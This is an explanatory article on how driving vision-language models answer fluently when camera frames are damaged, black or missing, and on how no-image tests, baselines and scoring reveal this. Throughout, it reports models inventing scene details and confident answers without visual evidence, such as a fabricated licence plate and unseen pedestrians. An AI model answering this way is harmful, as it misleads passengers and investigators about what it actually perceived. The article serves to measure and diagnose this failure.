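# Confident answers from degraded or missing camera input in driving vision-language models

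## What driving vision-language models receive from cameras and what they say

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. General-purpose VLMs answer questions about photographs, charts or screenshots. A driving VLM uses images of the road to describe the scene, predict what other road users will do and recommend an action. Researchers hope that such models can apply general knowledge to rare situations that ordinary driving software handles badly. Passengers and engineers can also read the output, since it is in plain language.

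A driving VLM's plain-language answers can mislead because they are often as fluent when the camera images are damaged, incomplete or missing as when they are intact. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that many models scored about as well with black frames as with real pictures.

### The cameras and the questions

Much of the testing uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a set of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed in Boston and Singapore from cars with six cameras. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring views overlap a little, and a 110-degree rear camera completes the view around the car. Each camera takes twelve pictures a second, and annotators labelled the objects at two moments per second, called keyframes. Rain accounts for 19.4% of keyframes and night for 11.6%,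 which leaves at least 69% in dry daylight. Testers who want fog or a dirty lens therefore usually have to add it with software.

nuScenes contains labelled objects but little language. Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *DriveLM*, added roughly 443,000 questions and answers to 4,871 of its keyframes. They took some answers from the existing labels, but people with driving experience wrote most of them, after watching the whole clip and with all six views in front of them. The tests in later sections mostly use four types of question. In the table, the "ego vehicle" is the one carrying the cameras.

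| Type | What it concerns | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which objects are present, where they are, how they are moving | What is the moving status of this object? | Going ahead |
| Prediction | What those objects may do next | What is the future state of this object? | It will keep going straight |
| Planning | Which actions would be safe or dangerous | What are safe actions for the ego vehicle? | Slow down gently, or hold speed |
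| Behaviour | The ego vehicle's own coming steering and speed | Predict the behaviour of the ego vehicle | Going straight, driving slowly |

Some types of answer depend on the camera images more than others. "Slow down gently" is decent advice on almost any street, but reliably telling whether a particular car is moving requires seeing that car.

### One question, from lens to sentence

In one multiple-choice perception question about a DriveLM frame, Xie and colleagues asked several models whether an object in the rear camera's picture was turning left, going ahead or turning right. They identified the object as c2 and gave its position as 0.5443, 0.5639. These numbers are fractions of the picture's width and height, measured from the top left corner, so the object is close to the centre. For a question about a single camera, the testers supply only that camera's picture, even though all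 six cameras recorded the moment. For questions about the whole scene, they supply up to six pictures in a fixed order.

The picture first goes to an image encoder, a network that divides it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The tokens carry information about shape, colour and position, but they have no labels such as "car". The language model learns during training which patterns of numbers go with which words.

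The language model then receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. It assigns a probability to every word-piece in its vocabulary as the next piece of the answer. The software picks one, appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. With V for the image tokens, Q for the question and a₁, a₂, … for the pieces of the answer:

p(answer | V, Q) = p(a₁ | V, Q) × p(a₂ | V, Q, a₁) × p(a₃ | V, Q, a₁, a₂) × …

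Given the real picture, Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba, produced "going ahead" and described a car in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle. Given a black frame, it again produced "going ahead", placed the object in the centre of the image and added that there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". The automatic grader gave each answer 75 points out of 100. The answer to the real picture was wrong about the object's position, since the object was in the rear camera's view and so cannot have been ahead of the car.

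This calculation still runs when V is useless. The encoder turns a black frame into the usual number of image tokens. The probabilities for the next piece add up to one whatever V contains, so the model can always pick a likely one. It can then continue largely from the text it has already written, because a sentence that begins "The object is located" has plenty of likely endings with or without a picture. The question also provides clues. The camera name and coordinates alone can suggest that a vehicle near the middle of the rear view is probably following in the same lane.

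A refusal is text like any other output, so a model produces one only if training has made it probable. DriveLM's training data probably does little to make refusals more likely, because Sima and colleagues let annotators skip questions that did not fit the frame, and a skipped question adds no example of the answer "cannot tell".

### Models that also plan a path

DriveFusionQA-4B is a current driving VLM in the strict sense. Its developers trained it to answer questions about driving scenes, and it outputs only text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output actions as well, usually a planned path in driving. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested DriveFusionQA-4B alongside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA that can also answer questions, in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*.

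By default, NVIDIA specifies sixteen images as input to Alpamayo 1.5, with four frames spanning 0.4 seconds from each of four cameras. Two cameras face forward, one wide and one telephoto, and one faces each side. The software shrinks each image from 1080 × 1920 to 320 × 576 pixels, about an eleventh of the original pixel count, so a distant pedestrian may occupy only a handful of pixels even when every camera is working perfectly. The model also receives text, such as a navigation instruction, and its ego history, which is the vehicle's own recent movement, given as sixteen positions at ten per second. It produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and a reasoning trace, which is text explaining the path.

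In August, NVIDIA released *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), a newer model in the family with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from November, introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter version small enough to run inside the vehicle. Edge generates reasoning only when needed, so stretches of routine driving may leave no record of the model's reasoning to read afterwards.

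According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super uses a large "reasoner" to interpret the video, text and ego history, and a smaller "action expert" to convert the reasoner's internal state into a path. The model therefore outputs text and path through different components, and the two may disagree. Their camera inputs can also differ. NVIDIA's published examples use a rear telephoto camera but no front telephoto for answering questions, and a front telephoto but no rear one for planning a path. If an engineer plans a path with one set-up and then questions the model with the other, the answers are based on partly different evidence from the path.

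Ego history makes it harder to tell what the cameras contributed. A car that has covered 16 metres in a straight line during the last 1.6 seconds will most likely cover about 64 more in the next 6.4, and that forecast needs no camera. The problem is worst in an open-loop test, which runs on recorded driving and compares the model's path with what the recorded vehicle did. The model's output doesn't change the recording, so if the planned path changes lanes, the neighbouring car carries on as before. A closed-loop test carries out each action in a simulator and renders new pictures from the new position, so a bad path affects what happens next.

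Sima and colleagues kept ego status out of their model, DriveLM-Agent, because it can raise open-loop scores considerably without necessarily improving real driving. For comparison, they also tested a rule that uses no image and returns the average training path for "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight". The rule's path was off by 4.57 metres on average, against 1.39 metres for the best version of DriveLM-Agent. Because DriveLM-Agent had no ego history to use, most of that improvement presumably came from the image.

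### Damaged, absent and insufficient images

People who say that a model "could not see" may mean quite different things, and the right answer differs with them.

Testers call controlled damage to an image a corruption. Xie and colleagues used fifteen corruptions, from snow to video compression, and Mammen and colleagues used glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. A damaged image still carries some evidence, so a confident answer to one is not automatically a fault. In one example from Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified a bus and a pedestrian in a darkened scene. A tester has to know how much evidence survived before faulting a model for its confidence.

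In a no-image test, the tester blacks out or removes the image and asks the same visual question. Any specific statement the model then makes about the scene is unsupported, even if it happens to be true. A single dead camera falls between degraded and missing input. Xie and colleagues list it as a corruption, but the image is absent for questions about that camera's view, and the failure may not matter for questions about other views.

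In the remaining condition, the images are clear but lack the information the question requires, which makes the problem easy to overlook. A single sharp frame may not show whether a car is turning. Xie and colleagues show a black sedan turning left, with only its indicator lights to signal the turn. GPT-4o answered "going ahead". They removed questions that depended heavily on several frames and favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer. This was sensible for a study of image damage, but it also discarded cases in which "cannot tell" would have been the right answer.

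The input can omit the camera view needed to answer a question, as well as the relevant moment in time. DriveLM's annotators had six views and the whole clip, whereas DriveLM-Agent receives one low-resolution front view, so the answer key can contain facts that the model could not have found. Alpamayo 1.5 has no rear camera in its default set-up, so a question about the car behind is unanswerable even in good weather. A monitor that checks image quality would catch a fogged lens or a dead camera, but it would not flag any of these cases.

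### Language prior, grounding and hallucination

When the pictures contribute little, the answer comes from the language prior, which is how likely the model makes each answer based on its training and the wording of the question, before any image is considered. Suppose that, for questions about moving status, the prior gives "going ahead" a probability of 0.8 and the two turns 0.1 each. "Turn left" becomes the more likely answer only if the picture favours it over "going ahead" by more than eight to one. A faint indicator light may not be strong enough evidence. A black frame favours neither, so "going ahead" remains the most likely answer. A neural network does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the prior affects its answers in a similar way.

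Human drivers also rely on priors. They expect the car behind them to keep following, and they are usually right. Priors become a problem when a reader mistakes an answer based on them for an observation.

An answer is grounded if it depends on what the supplied images show. An answer can be correct without being grounded, as Qwen2-VL's "going ahead" was for the black frame. A model that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian in a real picture is wrong, but its answer is still grounded. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a model uses its cameras. Developers also use "grounding" more narrowly, to mean drawing a box around the object that the text mentions. A box helps a reviewer check which object the text refers to, but it does not prove that the rest of the sentence came from the pixels inside it.

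Hallucination is text that describes things the images do not show. When Xie and colleagues simulated water splashed over the lenses, most of the replies in their published example listed traffic signals and pedestrians, though neither was visible in the images. Both are plausible at a city junction, so a reader would have trouble spotting the hallucination.

### Why developers want explanations

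Developers have practical reasons for wanting text from a vehicle. NVIDIA writes that having a reasoning trace alongside the path makes it easier to "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation", and it uses the traces in its safety validation. In its launch announcement for Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA called for driving decisions made "in a way developers can inspect, validate and trust". *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, also lists explanations for passengers among the uses of such text, and Sima and colleagues point to European rules that require explainability.

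All of these uses assume that the text depends on the scene. Suppose a car brakes late for a pedestrian, and its trace reads "pedestrian ahead, slowing down". An investigator would conclude that perception worked and look for the fault in the planning. If mud covered the front lens and the sentence came from the language prior, the investigator would be looking in the wrong place because of the trace. Tang and colleagues warn of a related risk, that a trace may rationalise an action that a separate part of the system produced.

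To find out whether a driving model's explanation reports what the cameras recorded, a tester has to change the images, keep the question fixed, and see whether the explanation changes. Reading the explanation more closely is not enough, because an explanation based on the images and one that isn't can be identical.

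## Testing a model with the cameras blacked out

In a no-image test, the tester asks a model the same questions with the real camera images and without them, then compares the answers. If the model scores equally well both times, its score on those questions doesn't show that it used the images.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, write the two responses as

r(image) = M(x, q) and r(no image) = M(∅, q)

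where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ the absence of an image. They infer from the comparison whether the model relied on the picture. The inference can go wrong. A model might read "going ahead" off a real picture and guess the same words from a black one, and the matching answers would then wrongly suggest that it ignored the picture. Two different answers, on the other hand, might reflect nothing more than randomness in how the software picks each word-piece. A tester can check for that by asking the question twice with the real image and counting how often the answer changes anyway.

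### DriveBench

Later driving studies build on DriveBench, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in January 2025 and presented at the ICCV computer vision conference that year. It covers 12 models and 17 settings. Its 19,200 frames come from 200 keyframes shot by six cameras, with one clean and fifteen corrupted versions of each image. The seventeenth setting is the no-image test, which uses black frames. Of the 20,498 questions, 19,237 belong to the tests with corrupted images. The no-image test uses the other 1,261: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behaviour. Half of the perception questions and all of the behaviour questions are multiple choice.

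For the no-image runs, Xie and colleagues replaced every picture with a black one and changed nothing else. The system prompt, which preceded each question, still included the statement that the model was "provided with up to six camera images", along with instructions to use them and to explain every choice. The researchers then used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo to grade each response out of 100 against a reference answer.

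GPT-4o's scores changed little without images. Its planning score fell from 75.75 to 73.21 and its prediction score from 51.30 to 49.05. Its scores on the other two tasks rose slightly, from 35.37 to 36.48 on perception and from 45.40 to 50.03 on behaviour.

These grades depend partly on how well the explanation is written, and a model can write a good explanation without seeing anything. For the multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy, the percentage of answers that were correct. The table gives the accuracies for eight of the twelve models.

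| Model | Perception, with images | Perception, black frames | Behaviour, with images | Behaviour, black frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
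| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 23.0 | 44.0 | 25.5 |

Some models score as well with the cameras blacked out as with normal images, while others score far worse. On perception, GPT-4o gained half a point without the images and Qwen2-VL 72B lost 36.5, though the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B lost only 2.5. Grades on the open-ended prediction questions also moved in both directions. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 49.35 to 5.57 and DriveLM-Agent from 44.33 to 4.70, but Dolphins, which like DriveLM-Agent was trained for driving, rose from 32.66 to 39.98.

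All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to any model a developer would choose now. It is more useful for learning how the test behaves.

People who saw the images did far better on perception, answering 93.3% correctly. They were tested on only 15 of the 200 keyframes, so this means 14 right answers out of 15, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. Even 70% would beat every model in the table. Xie and colleagues give no human score for black frames.

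### What a score is worth after chance and sampling error

The first step in interpreting a no-image score is to subtract the score expected from random guessing, which is 33.3% on the three-option perception questions. GPT-4o scored 25.7 percentage points above chance with images and 26.2 points above it without them. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 26.7 points above chance with images to 9.8 points below it without them.

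Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because "Going ahead" is the right answer to half of these questions, so a model that always gives it scores 50%. LLaVA-1.5 13B apparently did that, since it scored 50.0% with clean images, black frames and every corruption. Measured against 50%, GPT-4o's lead falls to 9.0 points with images and 9.5 without. A black frame cannot account for those 9.5 points, so they presumably come from the question, which names a camera and gives coordinates.

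The same result can support opposite conclusions depending on the baseline. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 7B the two previous keyframes along with the current one, and its perception accuracy was 61.0% with images and 51.5% with all frames black. They took the 51.5% as evidence that extra frames do not fix the problem. But a model would get about 51.5% by always answering "going ahead", and the extra frames widened the gap between the two conditions from 2.5 points to 9.5, so they may well have made the model rely more on its images.

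It is hard to be sure, because 200 questions leave a lot of room for luck. If a model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is p, its score on n questions will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for GPT-4o's 59.0% on 200 questions is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score should land within two standard errors of the truth, so the true figure is probably between 52% and 66%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.9 points if the tester treats the two runs as separate samples, so a change of less than ten points could be luck. GPT-4o's half-point change falls well within that range, while Qwen2-VL 72B's fall of 36.5 points is about eight standard errors, which is too large to be luck.

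Qwen2-VL 72B scored 23.5%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Many of its replies were probably refusals, which this scoring counts as wrong answers. The drop in its score may therefore come partly from a sensible reaction to a black frame.

Both runs use the same questions, so a tester who records the answer to each question can estimate the change in accuracy more precisely. Suppose b answers go from right to wrong when the images are blacked out, and c go from wrong to right. If b and c are similar, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(b + c) / n, where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points if 10 answers switch between right and wrong, and 5 points if 100 do.

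The individual answers also show how many questions the images affected, which the totals can't. GPT-4o got 118 perception questions right with images and 119 without. Those totals would be the same whether removing the images only turned one wrong answer right, or turned 81 right answers wrong and 82 wrong answers right, which would be most of the questions. Equal accuracy therefore shows that the benchmark doesn't reward using the images, but it doesn't show that the model never uses them.

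On the behaviour questions, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the images, only half a point above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The standard error at this level is 3.1 points, and reliably detecting a half-point loss would take more than 100,000 questions in each condition. GPT-4o's 24.0% with black frames is therefore no evidence of whether it used the images. A no-image test only works on questions that the model can answer well above chance when it has the images.

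DriveLM-Agent scored above chance on behaviour with the camera images, at 44.0%, and fell to chance without them, at 25.5%. Some of the 44.0% may reflect memory, because Xie and colleagues drew their keyframes from DriveLM's training data and had also trained DriveLM-Agent on DriveLM. Even so, the model needed the images to recall anything it had memorised.

Xie and colleagues also ran a smaller check on BDD-OIA, a dataset about which driving action to take. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's chosen actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that it chose. Black frames lowered Phi-3.5 from 29.09 to 15.44 and Qwen2-VL 7B from 20.67 to 15.44. A version of LLaVA scored 15.57 with images and 15.44 without them. The identical scores without images suggest that all three models fell back on the same fixed answer. Phi-3.5's score dropped by almost half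 here but did not drop on DriveBench's perception questions, so the effect of removing images depends on both the model and the question set.

### Yes-or-no questions about weather and junctions

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) reports a no-image test with 26,788 yes-or-no questions, far more than DriveBench used. The questions are about 520 images from DriveLM and BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, and a program worked out the right answers from existing labels. They take the driver's point of view, for example asking whether to turn on the headlights. Because about fifty questions share each image, the effective sample is much smaller than 26,788, but still larger than DriveBench's.

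They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, first with the image and then with a blank one. They told the models to answer "yes" or "no" and excluded any other reply from the accuracy figures. With images, accuracy on the weather questions ranged from 60.1% for Moondream 2B to 78.3% for LLaVA-OneVision 8B. Accuracy on the junction questions ranged from 63.7% to 80.2%.

Gangisetty and colleagues describe the models' performance without images as strong, but the article's accuracy tables cover only the runs with images. In a follow-up, the researchers asked some of the models to name the visual evidence for their answers. Without an image, these models often still gave confident driving recommendations but sometimes refused, with no consistent pattern.

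Their other figures can be used to estimate what a no-image score would have to beat. On the weather questions, one model, SmolVLM, was right on 43.8% of the questions whose answer was "yes", 85.8% of those whose answer was "no", and 66.7% overall. These numbers are consistent only if about 45% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always said "no" would score about 55%. On the questions drawn from DriveLM, the same calculation gives roughly one "yes" in four. Always saying "no" would get about three quarters of those right, so a no-image accuracy of 70% would be unremarkable. Five of the six models scored 72.1% or less on those questions *with* images.

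Leaving out unclear replies can also make accuracy misleading. If a model declines 90 of 100 questions about blank images and guesses 7 of the remaining 10 correctly, its accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a model that answered all 100 and got 70 right. A tester should report how many replies each percentage is based on.

### What to put in place of the image

Besides blacking out the frame, testers can deprive a model of visual evidence by zeroing the image features, removing the image from the request, or substituting a real image of something else. The choice of method can change the result as much as the choice of model.

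Xie and colleagues tried two of these on DriveLM-Agent, using DriveLM's original questions, in which "going ahead" is even more common than in DriveBench. The model got 95.56% of the perception questions right with real images and 64.91% with a black picture, in which every pixel was set to zero. When they set the features to zero instead, so that the language model received zeros in place of the encoder's description of the picture, accuracy rose back to 90.72%. On behaviour questions, accuracy under the same three conditions was 58.82%, 28.16% and 35.91%.

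The two methods give the language model different inputs. The encoder still turns a black picture into image tokens, and a model trained on ordinary road scenes has probably seen few tokens like them, so they may push it towards strange answers. Zeroed features seem to have left the language prior undisturbed, and on questions with such lopsided answers the prior is nearly always right. So 90.72% is the better estimate of what a model can score from the text alone, while 64.91% is the better forecast of its score when a camera sends black frames. Zeroing features requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only over the internet.

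Testers can easily leave the image out of a request to a general-purpose chat model, but this may be impossible with a driving model that expects a fixed set of cameras. Leaving the image out also doesn't reproduce a camera failure if the software substitutes a black image for the missing one.

The best measurements of the remaining option, a real but wrong image, come from outside driving. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions on ten subjects, including X-rays, documents and video frames. It tested each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject and a wrong image from a different subject. A language model judged each reply against a caption of the image the tested model had received. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the successor to Qwen2-VL 7B, answered as if it had the right image in 73.9% of cases with black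 images, 37.5% with wrong images from the same subject and 23.7% with wrong images from a different subject.

Part of the gap between black and wrong images comes from the scoring. The judge accepted a reply to a wrong image if the model described what the image really showed, but a black image has nothing to describe. The gap between the two kinds of wrong image is more informative because the same rule applied to both. Unsupported answers were more likely when the image was of the expected kind than when it was obviously out of place.

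Ahmed and colleagues had people label 420 replies to check the judge. The judge caught about 96% of the unsupported answers, but the labellers disagreed with about four in ten of its flags. The true rates are therefore probably lower than those above, although the ranking of the systems checked stayed the same.

The driving equivalent of a same-subject image is an image of another street. It has lanes, cars and traffic lights, so nothing about it looks wrong, and a model would receive one if the vehicle's software kept sending an old frame. Accuracy is a poor measure here because answers about the wrong street can match the answer key by chance. If 50% of the right answers are "going ahead" and left and right turns make up 25% each, a model that read the wrong street perfectly would still match the key 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375). Counting how often the answer changes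 when the street is swapped is more informative.

### Whether the prompt admits that the image is missing

DriveBench told the models in its prompt that they had images, but gave them only black frames. A tester could also say nothing about images, or say that they are missing and ask for a guess. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches. It covers general and medical images and has no driving questions, but it tests much stronger models than DriveBench does.

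Phantom-0 measures how often models produce mirages, which are descriptions of images they were never given, with no sign of doubt. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and each asks about a picture that isn't supplied. The test added no system prompt and used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the question asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas.

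The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to make answers more faithful to the image, but without an image it increased mirages. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL 7B to answer directly doubled its rate of unsupported answers to black and wrong images, from 44.7% to 89.9%. DriveBench's prompt both mentions images and requires a choice, so the models it tested might well have declined to answer more often under a neutral prompt.

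Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions without images, once with no comment and once with a note saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Although the questions were the same, accuracy was lower with the note on all three sets. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, the note lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in only five.

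They suggest that a model that assumes the image exists builds a plausible picture and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, while a model told to guess reasons more cautiously from the question alone. They have not identified the mechanism, and the result could also be a side effect of adding an instruction. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, a common way to find and discard questions that need no image, will miss some of those questions.

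To match a real camera failure as closely as possible, a vehicle test should usually keep the normal prompt, since the car's software will probably go on sending it after a camera fails. A second run, telling the model that the image is missing, is also useful. If the model refuses in that run but answers confidently under the normal prompt, it is able to refuse, and the normal prompt is preventing it from doing so.

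Asadi and colleagues also measured how much benchmark accuracy remains without images. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average, but that includes points anyone could get by guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% (877 out of 2,000) without them, so it kept 67% of its score. Guessing alone would score about 20%. After subtracting 20 points from both scores, the model kept 23.9 of 45.5 points, or a little over half, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to need an image.

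As a harder baseline than guessing, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model they tested and the average radiologist. Someone testing a driving model could do the same by training a text-only model on the driving benchmark's questions and answers. Since the text-only model reaches its score without camera images, only accuracy above that score is evidence that the driving model uses them.

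### Newer models

Models released since late 2025 still answer questions about images they don't have. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on 19,004 pairs of images and questions. The questions again cover medicine, documents and general knowledge, not driving. The image fits the question in a quarter of the pairs. The rest are split equally among black images, wrong images from the same subject and wrong images from another subject.

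The headline figures are the number of unsupported answers divided by the total number of pairs, including those with the right image, so a model that answers everything scores 75%, not 100%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images for which the model gave a confident answer. This raises the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 from 57.3% to 76.4%, for Kimi-K3 from 68.9% to 91.9%, and for GPT-5.4 from 72.6% to 96.8%.

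These rates probably overstate how often models made up what they saw. The judge looked only for signs of uncertainty, so a confident, correct description of a wrong image counted against the model. For the same reason, and because Phantom-0 attaches no image, the figures do not show that models got worse after late 2025. There is some evidence that larger models do better. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues measured rates of 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Their stricter judge compared each reply with the image, so these rates are not comparable with those for GPT-5.4 either.

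Miah and colleagues then changed the prompt so that each model had to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 classified only 15.3% of the unsuitable images as related to the question, Kimi-K3 16.1% and GPT-5.4 23.6%, but Llama 3.2 11B, a smaller open model, still classified 79.5% as related. The two prompts measure slightly different things, since the first is scored on what the model wrote and the second on the label it chose, but the drop for the strongest models is too large to dismiss. These models can often identify a blank or irrelevant image, yet they answer the question anyway under an ordinary prompt.

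## Checking whether the questions and the scoring hide the failure

A model can keep its score after losing its images because the test was easy to pass without them. Before drawing conclusions about the model, a tester should check whether the questions have predictable answers and whether the scoring gives points for things unrelated to the road.

### When one answer is usually right

The easiest check is to count how often each answer appears in the answer key. Xie and colleagues found that in about 78.6% of DriveLM's answers about the ego vehicle's behaviour, the vehicle is going straight. They also found that always answering "going ahead" to questions about how other road users are moving can be right more than 90% of the time. BDD-X, an older dataset of driving videos with written explanations, has the same problem, since most of its cars are stopping or going ahead.

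The 78.6% figure exaggerates how much guessing helps, because the behaviour questions ask about steering and speed together. In Xie and colleagues' published counts, no single combination, such as "going straight, driving fast", makes up more than about 24% of the answers. This is probably why DriveLM-Agent, with its image features set to zero, did very well on perception questions but poorly on behaviour questions. A tester should count how often each complete answer occurs, in the form the model has to give it.

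For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues picked 200 keyframes that made the answers more evenly distributed. "Going ahead" fell to half of the perception answers, and going straight fell to about 56% of the behaviour answers. They deliberately kept these as the most common answers to match real roads. But a model can still score 50% on perception by answering "going ahead" every time, as both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 apparently did.

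Calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer and then averaging the results makes this easy to spot. A model that always answers "going ahead" scores 100% on vehicles going ahead and 0% on left and right turns, so its average is 33.3%, the same as random guessing. The average would still be 33.3% if 95% of the vehicles were going ahead, so it also allows a fairer comparison between test sets.

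### Choosing questions that a model can answer

DriveBench favored questions that GPT-4o could answer, which may also have affected its results. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-4o got a question right, the frame must contain enough visual evidence. But GPT-4o may have guessed. Suppose it can't tell what 100 distant cars are doing and answers "going ahead" for all of them. If 70 are going ahead and 30 are turning, the filter keeps only the 70, although all the pictures were equally unclear. A model that always guesses "going ahead" would then score 100% on these questions, up from 70% before the filtering.

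The filter may also favour GPT-4o over the other eleven models. It can exaggerate any fall in GPT-4o's score when the images are damaged or removed, because some of the model's original right answers were lucky guesses that it won't repeat. This effect can't explain why GPT-4o's perception accuracy did not fall at all with black frames. The filter was also fairly loose. GPT-4o still got 41% of the perception questions wrong with clean images, partly because the researchers kept some questions that it failed but people could answer. A better filter would keep questions that people answer correctly with the image and can't answer without it.

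### Clues in the wording

DriveLM's questions name a camera and give an object's coordinates, which can be enough to guess how the object is moving. Xie and colleagues measured how much this helped Qwen2-VL 7B by drawing a red box around the object instead of giving its coordinates. With black frames and no box, the model had no clue to the object's position and scored 50.0%, the score it would get by always answering "going ahead". With black frames and coordinates, it scored 56.5%, so the text clue raised the score by 6.5 percentage points.

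With real images, the model scored 56.0% with boxes and 59.0% with coordinates in the question. The images therefore added 6.0 points with boxes and 2.5 points with coordinates. With only 200 questions, both gains could be due to chance, but boxes are still better for testing vision because removing the image also removes the box.

Multiple-choice options can contain clues that are harder to notice. The 2026 paper *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* found that when a VLM writes both the right answer and the wrong options, their wording differs subtly. Models trained on these questions quickly learn to pick the right wording and ignore the images. The researchers detected this by zeroing the trained models' visual input. To reduce the differences in wording, they took the wrong options from the right answers to other questions, so that all the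 options have a similar style. Borrowed options may not fit the scene in the question, though, so a tester should repeat the zeroed-image check afterwards.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

For yes-or-no questions, a tester can calculate the affirmation gap, which is a model's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer is "no". A positive gap means that the model leans towards "yes". Gangisetty and colleagues reported these figures for their questions about bad weather, with images supplied:

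| Model | Overall accuracy | When "yes" is right | When "no" is right | Affirmation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | +29.5 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | −42.0 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | −6.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. If "yes" means the driver should take a precaution, such as turning on the headlights, SmolVLM misses more than half of the cases that call for one, while PaliGemma misses about a third.

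Opposite biases can produce the same accuracy. Suppose a test has 50 questions whose answer is "yes" and 50 whose answer is "no". Model A leans towards "yes" and gets 45 of the "yes" questions and 25 of the "no" questions right. Model B leans towards "no" and gets 25 of the "yes" questions and 45 of the "no" questions right. Both score 70%, but A's affirmation gap is +40 points and B's is −40.

Now suppose the test has 20 "yes" questions and 80 "no" questions, and the models are as accurate on each kind as before. A gets 18 + 40 = 58 right and B gets 10 + 72 = 82, so B now appears far better. The average of a model's "yes" accuracy and its "no" accuracy is 70% for both models on both tests.

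The same thing happens with real models. On the questions that Gangisetty and colleagues drew from DriveLM, where only about a quarter of the answers are "yes", Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 78.8% overall and InternVL3 8B scored 72.1%. Qwen2.5-VL's lead disappears when each model's accuracy on "yes" questions is averaged with its accuracy on "no" questions, which gives 69.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 70.2% for InternVL3.

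A model's bias also depends on the questions. SmolVLM's gap was −42.0 points on weather but only −3.2 on junctions, so a tester can't assume that a gap measured on one test applies to another.

A large gap doesn't prove that a model ignores its images. Moondream said "yes" to 76.0% of the weather questions where that was right and to 53.5% of those where it was wrong. These two figures would be about the same if neither the image nor the question affected its answers. A no-image test would show whether the 22.5-point difference comes from the images or from the wording of the questions.

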